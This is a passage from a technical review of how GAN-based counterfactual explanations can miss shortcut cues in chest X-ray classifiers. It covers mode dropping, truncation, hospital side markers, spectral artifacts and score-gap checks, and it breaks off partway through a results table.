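The last row shows how much of the distance is sampling error. Images from StyleGAN, the best of the three models, were about four times as far from the real bedroom images as two samples of real bedroom images were from each other. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and another trained on kitchens generated too few chairs.

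Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. The researchers noted that the church GAN neglected people, who appeared in the photographs more often than fountains, and left the reason open. They described the generators as skipping difficult subtasks. Text and fine texture are also hard to draw, so generators may omit them even when they are common.

The distance can also miss what a GAN leaves out. It measures areas in pixels, so a missing wardrobe affects it far more than a missing letter. It doesn't measure a scanner's noise pattern, because a segmentation network has no class for it.

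### Layer inversion

Statistics on 10,000 images show that people are under-represented, but not what happens to a particular person in a photograph. Inversion can show what happens to that person if the search is good enough. The researchers found that ordinary inversion failed on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, even for images the GAN itself had generated, so they inverted only the later layers.

Split the generator into early layers, which turn the latent code $z$ into a large grid of intermediate values $r$, and late layers $G_f$, which turn $r$ into an image. Every image the whole generator can draw is then $G_f(r)$ for some $r$, so

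$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f).$$

A latent code affects the picture only through the grid of values that the early layers produce from it. If no grid makes the late layers draw a person, then no latent code can either. But the late layers may be able to draw a person from a grid that the early layers never produce. Layer inversion can therefore reveal omissions, but it cannot establish that the whole generator is able to draw something, and it will tend to undercount what the generator lacks.

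The search starts with an encoder, trained one layer at a time, that estimates the code for a photograph. It then adjusts the intermediate values $r$ to fit the photograph, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small so that $r$ stays close to something the early layers might produce. The method was over 99% accurate on the GAN's own images, so the researchers blamed the generator when objects in photographs were missing from the reconstructions. The penalty leaves a small gap in this reasoning, because the late layers might have drawn the object from values of $r$ that the penalty made the search less likely to reach.

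The most important finding for auditors was that the generators left people out and drew the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than drawing them badly or replacing them with noise. Reconstructions of church photographs omitted large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. Sometimes the generators replaced an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. A bedroom GAN given a dining room turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

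A GAN that treated the letter this way would produce an ordinary-looking X-ray without a letter, and nothing in the reconstruction or the counterfactual would suggest that a cue was missing. Some synthetic X-rays do have blurred letters, which give the auditor a reason to look further. But because GANs sometimes omit cues without leaving a blur, a realistic image is no evidence that the generator has kept every cue.

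### How truncation works

Truncation makes a generator's output look better by avoiding unusual codes. In StyleGAN, a small network first converts the random numbers into an intermediate code $w$, and truncation moves this code towards the average $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi (w - \bar w)$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves every code unchanged, while $\psi = 0$ replaces each one with the average, so the generator produces the same image every time. Typical values for attractive samples are 0.5 and 0.7.

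BigGAN, which generates images of a requested class, truncates differently. It resamples any random number in the latent code that lies too far from zero and leaves the others unchanged, whereas StyleGAN's formula pulls all codes inwards.

Suppose one number in the code follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the generator draws the letter only when this number exceeds 2. Under StyleGAN's formula, the shrunken value exceeds 2 only if the original value exceeds $2/\psi$.

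| $\psi$ | Original value needed | Share of samples with the letter | Expected number in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 228 |
| 0.7 | 2.86 | 0.21% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

Shrinking with a moderate-looking setting of 0.5 makes the letter about 700 times rarer, but an extreme enough starting value could still produce it. BigGAN's method instead rejects starting values beyond a cut-off, and a cut-off at 2 standard deviations would remove the letter from the generator's range altogether.

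Truncation instead makes cues that belong to the typical image more common. If a cue appears whenever the number is within 1 standard deviation of the average, the share of images with that cue rises from 68% to 85% at $\psi = 0.7$ and to 95% at 0.5. This calculation is simplified, because StyleGAN's intermediate codes need not be Gaussian and a real cue may depend on many numbers.

*Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, 2023) measures the loss of variety in BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The test gives a weight to every real and generated image. It keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the two weighted collections match in their average similarity to a set of reference images. If the generator produces nothing like a particular real image, the test can match the collections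 only by reducing that image's weight, sometimes to zero.

With the truncation parameter at 1.0, only 14 real images had a weight of zero, compared with 3,420 at 0.2, the strictest setting. A related score, for which 1 is perfect and real training images get 1.16, worsened from 2.08 at a truncation of 1.0 to 2.44 at 0.8, 3.02 at 0.6 and 6.35 at 0.2. Images with a weight of zero are good candidates for inspection, though the generator may still be able to draw them. For monarch butterflies, BigGAN-deep was worst at swarms and at butterflies that filled much of the picture.

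Diffusion models have a similar control called *guidance*. At each denoising step, classifier guidance pushes the image towards a higher classifier score for the requested class, which makes the result more typical of that class. Ravuri and colleagues tested it on ADM, a diffusion model from 2021. A guidance strength of 1 gave the best match with real images, lowering the score from 2.99 to 2.29. Stronger guidance reduced variety, and at a strength of 10 the score was 5.16. The number of real images with zero weight rose to as many as 650. In BigGAN-deep, by contrast, every tightening of the truncation made the match worse.

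### Sampling and searching under truncation

Truncation affects an explanation differently depending on whether the program samples codes at random or searches for them. An auditor might generate 1,000 images, sort them by the classifier's score and look for patterns in the highest-scoring ones. At $\psi = 1$, about 23 of the 1,000 images would contain the Gaussian letter. At $\psi = 0.5$, there would be only a 3% chance that any did. The auditor would almost certainly miss the shortcut, although the generator could draw it and the classifier would respond strongly to it.

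A search does not depend on luck in this way, because it can keep moving a code in whatever direction raises the score, even well beyond 2 standard deviations, if it has a gradient to follow. It can also use codes that sampling never produces. De Mitri and colleagues describe Image2StyleGAN, which searches over 18 separate StyleGAN codes of 512 numbers each instead of one. It can therefore adjust 9,216 numbers, which gives it a larger range. However, the generator had little or no training on such codes, so the pictures may become unnatural or work as adversarial examples.

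To prevent this, many programs add a penalty for moving away from the average. De Mitri and colleagues give the example of pixel2style2pixel, an encoder for StyleGAN whose training includes a term that favours codes near the average. Such a penalty brings the restriction back. Let $c$ be the number that controls the letter, and suppose that the code that best fits a certain photograph has $c = 2.3$, so the letter is visible. A penalised inversion might minimise

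$$(c - 2.3)^2 + \lambda c^2,$$

where the first term stands for the mismatch with the photograph and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is $c = 2.3/(1 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.25$ this is 1.84, which is below 2, so the letter disappears from the reconstruction. Any $\lambda$ above 0.15 has the same effect.

The penalty also affects which counterfactual the search finds. Suppose a healthy patient's code has $c = 0$, and the search can change the classifier's output to "pneumonia" either by adding the letter, a move of 2, or by clouding the lungs, a move of 1 along another direction. With a squared penalty, adding the letter incurs 4 and clouding the lungs incurs 1, so the search clouds the lungs. If the program also shrinks every code with $\psi = 0.5$ before drawing it, and applies the penalty to the codes before shrinking, both moves double and the penalties become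 16 and 4. The explanation shows the medically sensible change because the shortcut is unusual among the training images, however much weight the classifier gives it.

Running the search again with $\psi = 1$ and no penalty takes little compute and helps tell truncation from mode dropping. If the letter appears, the earlier restriction had hidden it. If it doesn't, the generator may have dropped it, or the search may have failed for some other reason.

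### Precision, recall and coverage

Researchers usually describe the trade-off between realism and variety with two numbers. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and *recall* is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. Mode dropping lowers recall but can leave precision unchanged. As Li and Malik point out, a generator that produces only a few kinds of image can achieve high precision if it produces them well. Truncation typically raises precision and lowers recall.

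Both numbers are estimated from samples, so computing them requires a rule for when an image counts as "among" the others. The usual method, from 2019, converts every image into features with a pre-trained network. To compute recall, it surrounds each generated image with a sphere that reaches its $k$th nearest generated neighbour, then counts the real images that fall inside at least one sphere.

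This can fail badly when generated images are sparse. For example, suppose images are points on a line, with generated images at 0, 1, 10 and 11, a real image at 5, and $k = 1$. Every sphere has a radius of 1, so the real image falls outside all of them and recall is 0. Removing the generated images at 1 and 11 leaves two that are 10 apart. Their spheres grow to a radius of 10 and recall rises to 1, although the generator has become less varied.

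*M3-Score* (2026) found this effect with radiology images. When the researchers removed 80% of the generated set, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 using one layer's features, and it rose for all 12 layers they tried. *Coverage*, which draws the spheres around real images and counts how many contain a generated image, correctly fell for all 12. When Ravuri and colleagues deleted whole classes from a collection, recall substantially overestimated the presence of the missing classes, and coverage overestimated it less. *CADMA* (2026) adds that two generators with similar recall can fail in different ways.

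With those reservations, recent measurements do not support a simple ranking of diffusion models above GANs. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) scored several ImageNet generators with the same software:

| Generator | Type | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (2018) | GAN | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | GAN | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| GigaGAN (2023) | GAN | 0.74 | 0.70 |
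| ADM (2021) | Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LDM (2022) | Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.93 |

BigGAN is clearly the worst, so judging later GANs by results from 2018 exaggerates their weakness. The diffusion models have slightly higher recall than the best GANs, but StyleGAN-XL has the highest coverage.

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) gives published precision and recall values for a partly different set of models. BigGAN-deep has the highest precision, 0.87, and by far the lowest recall, 0.28. StyleGAN-XL has a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.57 for DiT and 0.59 for SiT, both diffusion-type models. The paper's own models, which draw an image in a single step as a GAN does, range from 0.56 to 0.62. The other paper gives StyleGAN-XL a recall of 0.74, so such figures are comparable only within one set of measurements.

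None of these scores shows whether a generator can draw a particular small cue. They depend on features from a network that may barely respond to a letter in the corner of a film. If the network gives similar features to films with and without the letter, a GAN that reproduced every patient's anatomy but left out every letter could still have a coverage close to 1.

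## Text markers, scanner traces and fine texture

GAN counterfactuals are most likely to miss the kinds of cue that classifiers use and generators fail to reproduce. A cue can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and the evidence for each mostly comes from different research. Radiology researchers have found classifiers using markers and other traces of the hospital where an image was taken, while researchers trying to detect fake images have measured what GANs draw badly.

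### Hospital marks as shortcuts

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. One network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

Recognising the hospital is very useful to a pneumonia classifier trained on such films, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random film with pneumonia scores higher than a random film without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

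A network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test films, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films and 0.733 on the NIH's. The pooled AUC is higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it contain one film from each hospital, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank those pairs correctly. On films from Indiana, the third system, the AUC was 0.815.

These comparisons don't show whether the network exploited the difference in pneumonia rates or whether the hospitals differed in some other way. The researchers therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the network did about as well on films from Indiana as on the pooled films. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network did better on the pooled films but not on those from Indiana.

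It is less clear how the network recognised the hospital. The researchers divided each film into 49 regions and mapped how strongly each one indicated the NIH. So many regions did that the influence of the side markers stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average. A scanner trace spread over the whole film could explain this, but so could a difference in brightness or in how technicians position patients. The researchers said they could not fully assess what other factors contributed.

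DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that a journal published in 2021, tied a shortcut to particular marks. They copied the way other researchers had trained COVID-19 classifiers, using two datasets:

| Dataset | Films without COVID-19 | Films with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | From 112,120 films at the NIH | From 408 films in scientific papers and on websites |
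| II | From 96,270 films at one hospital in Valencia | From 1,596 films at several hospitals in the same region |

In Dataset I, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly. Classifiers trained on either dataset did well on new films from the same dataset and poorly on films from the other, even though DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in Dataset II. Classifiers trained on Dataset I lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II.

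Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative films. They also highlighted arrows and notes that appeared only in the films from papers and websites. Some highlighted areas where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19, such as the edges of the film and the diaphragm.

To check the heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The positive film's predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. The negative film's rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive film's log odds as much, and that only four raised the negative film's log odds more. This test used one pair of films, so it shows that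 a marker can have an enormous effect but not how large the effect usually is.

The patient's position mattered too. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative film into its top corners, where they tended to be in the positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57.

The evidence is thinner for small objects. *Analyzing Overlaid Foreign Objects in Chest X-rays* (Roy and Santosh, 2023) reviews work on buttons, coins, tubes and pacemakers, and warns that programs can mistake such objects for disease. A button can resemble the small round shapes that suggest tuberculosis. Confusing the two is a mistake about shape, whereas a shortcut arises when an object accompanies the disease in the training data, as a chest tube does when doctors have already treated a collapsed lung. Medical devices have many chances to become shortcuts because intensive care patients often have several. One comparison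 described in the review covered 90 devices of seven kinds in 40 patients.

### GANs that did draw the markers

DeGrave and colleagues also trained GANs on their two datasets. These GANs frequently added or removed side markers and notes, so GANs can show text. The same GANs changed the brightness of the film's borders and the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19.

The method was CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. One, $G$, turns a negative film $x$ into a film that should pass for positive, and the other, $F$, turns a positive film $y$ into one that should pass for negative. Each has its own discriminator, and training minimises

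$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F) + \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1.$$

The first two terms reward converted films that the discriminators accept. The last two penalise any difference between the original film and the film after it has been converted and then converted back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Two features of this setup made it easier for the counterfactuals to show the markers. Each generator receives the whole X-ray, so it can copy a letter from the input instead of drawing it from a latent code. The markers also differed between the classes, and were so consistent within each collection that they remained visible when the researchers averaged all its films into one picture. The discriminator could therefore easily have rejected a converted film that kept its old marker.

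A weaker shortcut would put less pressure on the generator to change it. Suppose that 30% of positive films and 20% of negative films carry a certain letter, and that the generator converts everything else perfectly but leaves the letters alone. An ideal discriminator would then give a film with the letter a probability of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, of being real, and a film without it 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfect conversion would produce, so the generator could easily leave the letters unchanged, even though a classifier could still gain a little accuracy by using them.

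The GANs also trained without the classifiers, so the changes they made show how the two groups of films differ, but the classifiers may use only some of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on the converted films. The classifiers reliably assigned the films to the new class, and the researchers concluded that the GANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used.

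That conclusion goes further than the result supports. A classifier might add up five cues, each counting +1 if it points to COVID-19 and −1 if it doesn't, and output "positive" when the total is above zero. A film on which all five point to COVID-19 scores 5. Reversing two of them leaves a score of 1, and reversing three gives −1, so flipping the output requires changing a majority of the cues. But if one of the five is the marker, and it counts for 6 while the others still count for 1 each, the same film scores 10, and reversing the marker alone flips the output by bringing the score to −2.

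Reliable flips thus suggest that the altered cues together outweighed the unaltered ones, however many there were. The markers may have caused many of the flips, since a single marker moved the score so much in the swap experiment. The generators might also have flipped some answers by adding artifacts, since CycleGANs can hide faint signals in their output. An artifact shared by both generators probably doesn't explain the flips, because the answers changed in both directions, but each generator could have added a different one.

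### Why other generators lose text and objects

When a generator works from a latent code, the code must determine which marker appears and its style, position and angle, because there is no letter to copy. Radiographers may place the marker almost anywhere near the edge. As the previous section explained, omitting the marker may give the generator a lower loss than drawing it badly.

Researchers also usually shrink images before training. If they reduce a film from 2,048 pixels across to 256, a letter 40 pixels high becomes 5 pixels high, and a catheter 6 pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel. The discriminator then never receives a legible letter, so a generator that draws a smudge matches its training data. A classifier that takes larger images can still detect the letter. Even one that takes the same small images may learn to associate a smudge in that corner with pneumonia.

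Devices are in one respect even harder for a generator to draw, because it has to learn each kind in many positions and combinations. This may be why Segal and colleagues' GAN drew side tags but few devices.

### Detail that people can hardly see

Text and tubes are visible to anyone who looks, but other cues consist of fine grain. Researchers study these by *spatial frequency*, which is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. The change from a dark lung to a pale heart has a low frequency because it extends over much of the film. Grain that changes from one pixel to the next has a high frequency. The finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so a row of 256 pixels can hold at most 128 light-dark cycles.

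The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad bands (low frequencies) to the finest stripes (high frequencies), and gives the strength of each. Together, these strengths form the image's *spectrum*. Researchers can delete some of the waves and turn the rest back into a picture. Keeping only the low frequencies blurs the image, while keeping only the high ones leaves grain and faint edges.

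Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a network separately on the high and low frequencies of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They present eight test images that the network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone, which people can barely make out. The network misclassified the same eight from the low frequencies, although people would see those versions as almost identical to the originals. Wang and colleagues selected these images, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

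They also trained new networks on only part of the spectrum and tested them on the ordinary photographs. Networks trained on low frequencies were right 62% to 77% of the time, depending on the cut-off. Those trained on high frequencies were right 9% to 20% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. These scores suggest that high frequencies carry little usable information, but they may understate it, because low frequencies dominate ordinary photographs and these networks had never seen them.

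A test on a network that finds objects in larger photographs avoids this problem, because the network was trained on complete images. Its score on a standard accuracy measure was 35.6% on the full photographs, 27.5% on the low frequencies and 10.7% on the high ones. Some of the loss is unsurprising, because people also struggle to recognise small objects in blurred pictures. But Wang and colleagues also found 1,684 images in which the network recognised some objects better after the blurring, for no reason a person could see. Like *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they attribute such behaviour to patterns that networks detect but people don't.

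In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally assume is almost impossible. On X-rays from other hospitals, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Networks trained only on high frequencies did well even when no anatomy was discernible. Those trained on low frequencies also did well until the blurring became severe, so the information is not confined to fine texture.

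The cue for race is also not confined to one part of the film. Networks could usually predict race nearly as well from a ninth of the film as from the whole. Networks trained on films from a single type of equipment or a single hospital also predicted race well, which makes a scanner trace an unlikely explanation. For *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, a team that included four radiologists examined a random sample of heatmaps and found no pattern that could explain the predictions.

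Researchers disagree about what the networks detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. It attributes predictions of race to other characteristics that differ between groups. Gichoya and colleagues had found that, in their own data, age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the X-rays. The ultrasound result may not apply to X-rays, and the test by Gichoya and colleagues cannot rule out characteristics it did not include.

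The X-ray result is a warning to auditors that a classifier might use race as a shortcut if doctors diagnosed a disease more often in patients of one race. Nobody would then know what to look for in the counterfactual. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their result does not establish that diagnostic classifiers rely on it. There is a similar gap in the evidence that classifiers rely on scanner noise. The hospital study comes closest, but it did not separate noise from markers, and whatever identified the hospital was still detectable after the researchers reduced every film to 224 by 224 pixels.

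### How enlargement distorts fine detail

A typical GAN generator begins with a small grid of values and enlarges it in steps, usually doubling the width each time. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced errors in the spectrum of generated images to this enlargement. One common method inserts zeros between the existing values, so the row 4, 6, 8 becomes 4, 0, 6, 0, 8, 0. The other fills the gaps by copying or averaging the neighbours, and averaging turns the same row into 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Learned filters then adjust the result.

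Inserting zeros creates a strong pattern of fine stripes that the small grid did not contain. Let $a$ be a row of $N$ values and $\hat a_k$ the strength and position of its wave at frequency $k$. After zeros double the length of the row, its transform is

$$\hat a^{\text{zero}}_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j \, e^{-2\pi i \, (2j)k / 2N} = \hat a_k, \qquad \hat a^{\text{zero}}_{k+N} = \hat a^{\text{zero}}_k.$$

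The transform repeats itself, so the new high frequencies are copies of the low ones. Broad differences in brightness reappear as fine stripes.

Averaging multiplies this transform by $1 + \cos(\pi k/N)$. The factor is 2 for the broadest waves and 0 at $k = N$, the finest pattern the longer row can hold. At $k = N/2$, the finest pattern in the original row, the factor is 1, so averaging halves the strength of that detail relative to the broad shapes.

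Neither method supplies correct new detail, so the learned filters have to. Durall and colleagues tested whether they can by training an autoencoder with an added penalty for errors in the spectrum. A single 3×3-pixel filter could not correct the errors, nor could three, but three 5×5-pixel filters could remove most of the distortion.

The errors are large enough to distinguish generated images from real ones. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) examines the top quarter of the frequency range in face images 1,024 pixels across. In real photographs, the strength of these frequencies at first fell with about the fourth power of frequency. At that rate it would drop to 32% of its starting value by the end of the range, but it levelled off before then. In most generators' images, it fell more slowly than the first power, which would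 leave more than 75%. StyleGAN2's images were closer to the real ones until the very highest frequencies.

Dzanic and colleagues then described each image by two numbers, the amount of high-frequency content and how fast it fell as frequency increased. A simple classifier given only these numbers distinguished real images from generated ones with 99.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was 88.8% for images 256 pixels across, which contain less high-frequency information.

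Both images in a counterfactual explanation may show the generator's grain instead of the scanner's, and the classifier might respond to this change in texture.

### Why the discriminator tolerates the errors

Fake images are easy to detect, yet the discriminator doesn't force the generator to correct them. To find out why, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested each network separately in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*.

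To test a discriminator, they removed the generator and used the discriminator's feedback to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. Some of the images were artificial, with equally strong patterns at a low and a high frequency. The feedback corrected both at about the same pace. The discriminators handled faint content poorly at any frequency, but had no particular difficulty with high frequencies. In ordinary photographs the high frequencies are also the faintest, so discriminators can seem unable to detect fine detail.

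This distinction helps predict which cues a GAN will lose. The sharp edge of a metal letter contains strong high frequencies, so a discriminator can in principle respond to it. A GAN may lose faint scanner noise even if the noise consists of broad bands. Both cues are also affected by the way discriminators shrink the image as they process it, because every method of shrinking that Schwarz and colleagues tried left artifacts in the feedback.

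They trained generators to memorise ten images through direct pixel-by-pixel comparison, without a discriminator. Converted from decibels, the mean squared error on the artificial images was roughly 56 times as high for a generator that enlarged by averaging as for one that inserted zeros. On celebrity faces, which contain much less fine detail, it was about 6 times as high. The averaging generator also learned the low frequencies first, as neural networks often do according to *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021). Averaging made strong fine patterns hard to draw even when the generator had only ten images to learn and exact feedback on every pixel.

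A second discriminator that sees only the spectrum can help. Schwarz and colleagues added one to StyleGAN2, then measured how often a classifier could recognise the generated images from their spectra (50% is ideal) and the images' FID (lower is better).

| Training images | Recognised, original | Recognised, with second discriminator | FID, original | FID, with second discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
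| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The spectra improved in every case, but overall image quality, measured by FID, got worse. It worsened most for the dog images, whose spectra had improved most.

### Whether the defect is inherent

In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) argued that GANs do not have to distort the spectrum. They reasoned that a generator's early layers work on grids too small to hold the highest frequencies, so the last enlargement step must cause the distortion. They changed only that step in three kinds of GAN trained on celebrity faces 128 pixels across.

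All 15 generators that inserted zeros at the last step produced images with the wrong spectrum. Of the 24 that copied or averaged neighbouring values instead, 22 produced images with a spectrum close to that of real faces, at about the same image quality. Their images also fooled the detector that Dzanic and colleagues had proposed. GANs therefore don't have to distort the spectrum.

The fix is less general than this result suggests. StyleGAN2 already enlarges by averaging, but Schwarz and colleagues still found too much content at the highest frequencies in their tests. More importantly for auditors, a correct spectrum does not mean the generator can draw a particular cue. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared average spectra from 4,000 images by eye, and an average can match even when individual images lack a pattern that only one scanner produces. These spectra also record how strong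 each frequency is but not where its waves lie, so images with the same spectrum can look completely different.

The remedy could even make some cues harder to draw. Averaging suits faces because they contain little fine detail, but it was the worst method for the artificial images with strong fine patterns. A generator that uses averaging might match the typical film closely and still smooth out the heavy grain of an unusual scanner. All these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used GANs of that time, so an auditor with a newer generator would have to measure its spectrum.

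### Random noise in StyleGAN

StyleGAN can draw realistic texture without its latent code controlling the details. At each resolution, it adds a grid of random numbers, which it uses to set features such as the exact position of individual hairs. The image depends on both the latent code $z$ and this noise $n$, so it can be written $G(z, n)$.

The search for a counterfactual normally changes only $z$. If the program keeps the same noise throughout, the random part of the texture starts out the same in the "before" and "after" pictures. If it draws new noise for each picture, the texture differs by chance, not because of the classifier. $z$ still affects the texture indirectly, because it controls layers that can strengthen or weaken the noise. A search might therefore reveal that the classifier responds to the *amount* of grain, but it could hardly produce one scanner's particular pattern.

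Some inversion programs adjust the noise as well as the code to get a closer match. A full-size noise grid for a picture 256 pixels across has 65,536 values, compared with 512 in the code, so it can store a lot of detail. The reconstruction may then reproduce the scanner's grain, or even part of a letter, but the search that follows can't change these details because it adjusts only the code. Letting the search adjust the noise too would remove this limit, but the search could then alter the picture almost as freely as if it edited pixels directly, and adversarial examples would probably return.

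### Detail finer than the generator's pixels

Choosing different layers cannot restore detail that is too fine for the generator's image size. When a film is reduced from 2,048 pixels across to 256, a pattern survives only if each light-dark cycle spanned at least 16 original pixels. Anything finer disappears or, if the reduction is done poorly, turns into a false, coarser pattern.

This loss of fine detail makes the explanations miss cues only if the classifier takes larger images than the generator produces. If both work at 256 pixels, neither has the finer detail. If the classifier takes 512-pixel images, the program has to enlarge the generator's output before scoring it, and the upper half of the frequency range contains nothing the generator produced. Hidden cues can still do harm when the two sizes match. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUC above 0.95 from films reduced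 to 160 by 160 pixels, and did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

The following table assumes that the auditor compares each photograph with its reconstruction side by side.

| Kind of cue | Typical example | Likely cause of loss | Visible in the reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Side marker, "PORTABLE" label | The generator omits or blurs letters, or shrinking makes them illegible | Usually, as a missing or smudged letter |
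| Small objects | Chest tube, pacemaker, button | Each kind is rare and can appear in many positions | Usually, if the viewer checks for objects |
| Position and borders | Shoulders at the top of the film | Inversion favours typical codes | Yes, as a shift in the anatomy |
| Scanner noise | Faint pattern on every film from one machine | The discriminator gives little feedback on faint content | Rarely by eye, sometimes in an amplified residual |
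| Fine texture | Grain of bone or lung | Enlargement distorts it, or random noise replaces it | Rarely, because the replacement looks plausible |
| Detail below the generator's pixel size | Very thin wire, fine print | Shrinking before training | Only beside the full-size photograph |
| Signals spread over the whole film | Whatever reveals race in X-rays | Unknown | Probably not |

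## Comparing the classifier's scores on photographs and reconstructions

A viewer who compares a photograph with its reconstruction will usually notice a missing letter, but rarely missing scanner noise. The classifier may respond to both. An auditor's first check should therefore use the classifier itself: score each photograph, reconstruct it with no other change, and score the reconstruction. The *score gap* is the difference,

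$$g(x) = f(x) - f(G(z_0)).$$

In the invented pneumonia example, the first patient's gap is 2.0, which is the weight of the marker. An auditor could have measured this gap without suspecting that the classifier used markers. The check takes little extra work because the explanation program has to invert every photograph anyway.

### Running the check

The reconstructions should come from the same program and settings as the explanations, because truncation or a penalty on unusual codes can remove a cue that the generator can draw. The photographs should not be in the generator's training data, because a generator that has memorised a training film may reproduce a letter that it would lose when reconstructing a new patient's film.

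If the classifier takes larger images than the generator produces, the auditor can also score the photograph after shrinking it to the generator's size and enlarging it again. Any fall in the score on the resized photograph comes from lost resolution, and any further fall on the reconstruction comes from the generator or the inversion.

The auditor can separate those two causes by inverting some of the GAN's own images, as in the control described earlier, but comparing the classifier's scores instead of the pictures. Liu and colleagues inverted 50,000 training photographs to find out what their GANs omitted, so inversion on this scale is practical. They used a pre-trained network to measure how much the reconstructions differed from the photographs, but did not measure how a classifier scored them.

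A small change in a score near 0 or 1 can be a large change in log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log odds by 2.3, slightly more than a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 does. The gap is therefore worth calculating in log odds as well.

Researchers use a similar comparison to detect adversarial examples. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) relies on the predicted class changing after reconstruction for adversarial images but not for ordinary ones. The method worked less well when the perturbation was large, because the reconstruction then suppressed less of it.

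Measurements of counterfactuals often start from the reconstruction, which leaves the score gap out. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, tested whether a counterfactual made for one classifier, $f_b$, also changed the score of another, $f_1$. Their measure is

$$\frac{f_1(G(z')) - f_1(G(z_0))}{f_b(G(z')) - f_b(G(z_0))},$$

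and every score in it belongs to a generated image. Similarly, one experiment in *LeapFactual* (2025) measures how far the counterfactuals differ from the reconstructions. This is a sensible way to isolate what the search changed, but a method could do well on such measures after inversion had removed the classifier's main cue.

*GRAIL* (2026), a paper on time series, gives another reason to test the generator directly. It checked whether real measurements fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, and found that the predictions were poorly calibrated for the groups of data on which the explanations scored best for faithfulness.

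### Results for three chest X-ray classifiers

Cohen and colleagues compared scores in this way in 2021. They used an autoencoder rather than a GAN, but the same logic applies because the encoder performs the inversion and the decoder can produce only what it has learned to produce. They tested three classifiers. XRV-all was trained on seven chest X-ray datasets, and XRV-mimic_ch was trained on one of those seven. The third came from the company JF Healthcare and had at one point ranked first in a public competition.

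For each condition, they separately averaged the scores of 500 films with the label and 500 without it, before and after reconstruction. In the table, atelectasis is a partly collapsed or airless lung, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, effusion is fluid around the lungs, and pneumothorax is air around a lung. The *class difference* is the mean score of the films with the label minus the mean score of those without it.

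| Classifier | Condition | Films with it | Films without it | Class difference | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Atelectasis | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.22 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 17% |
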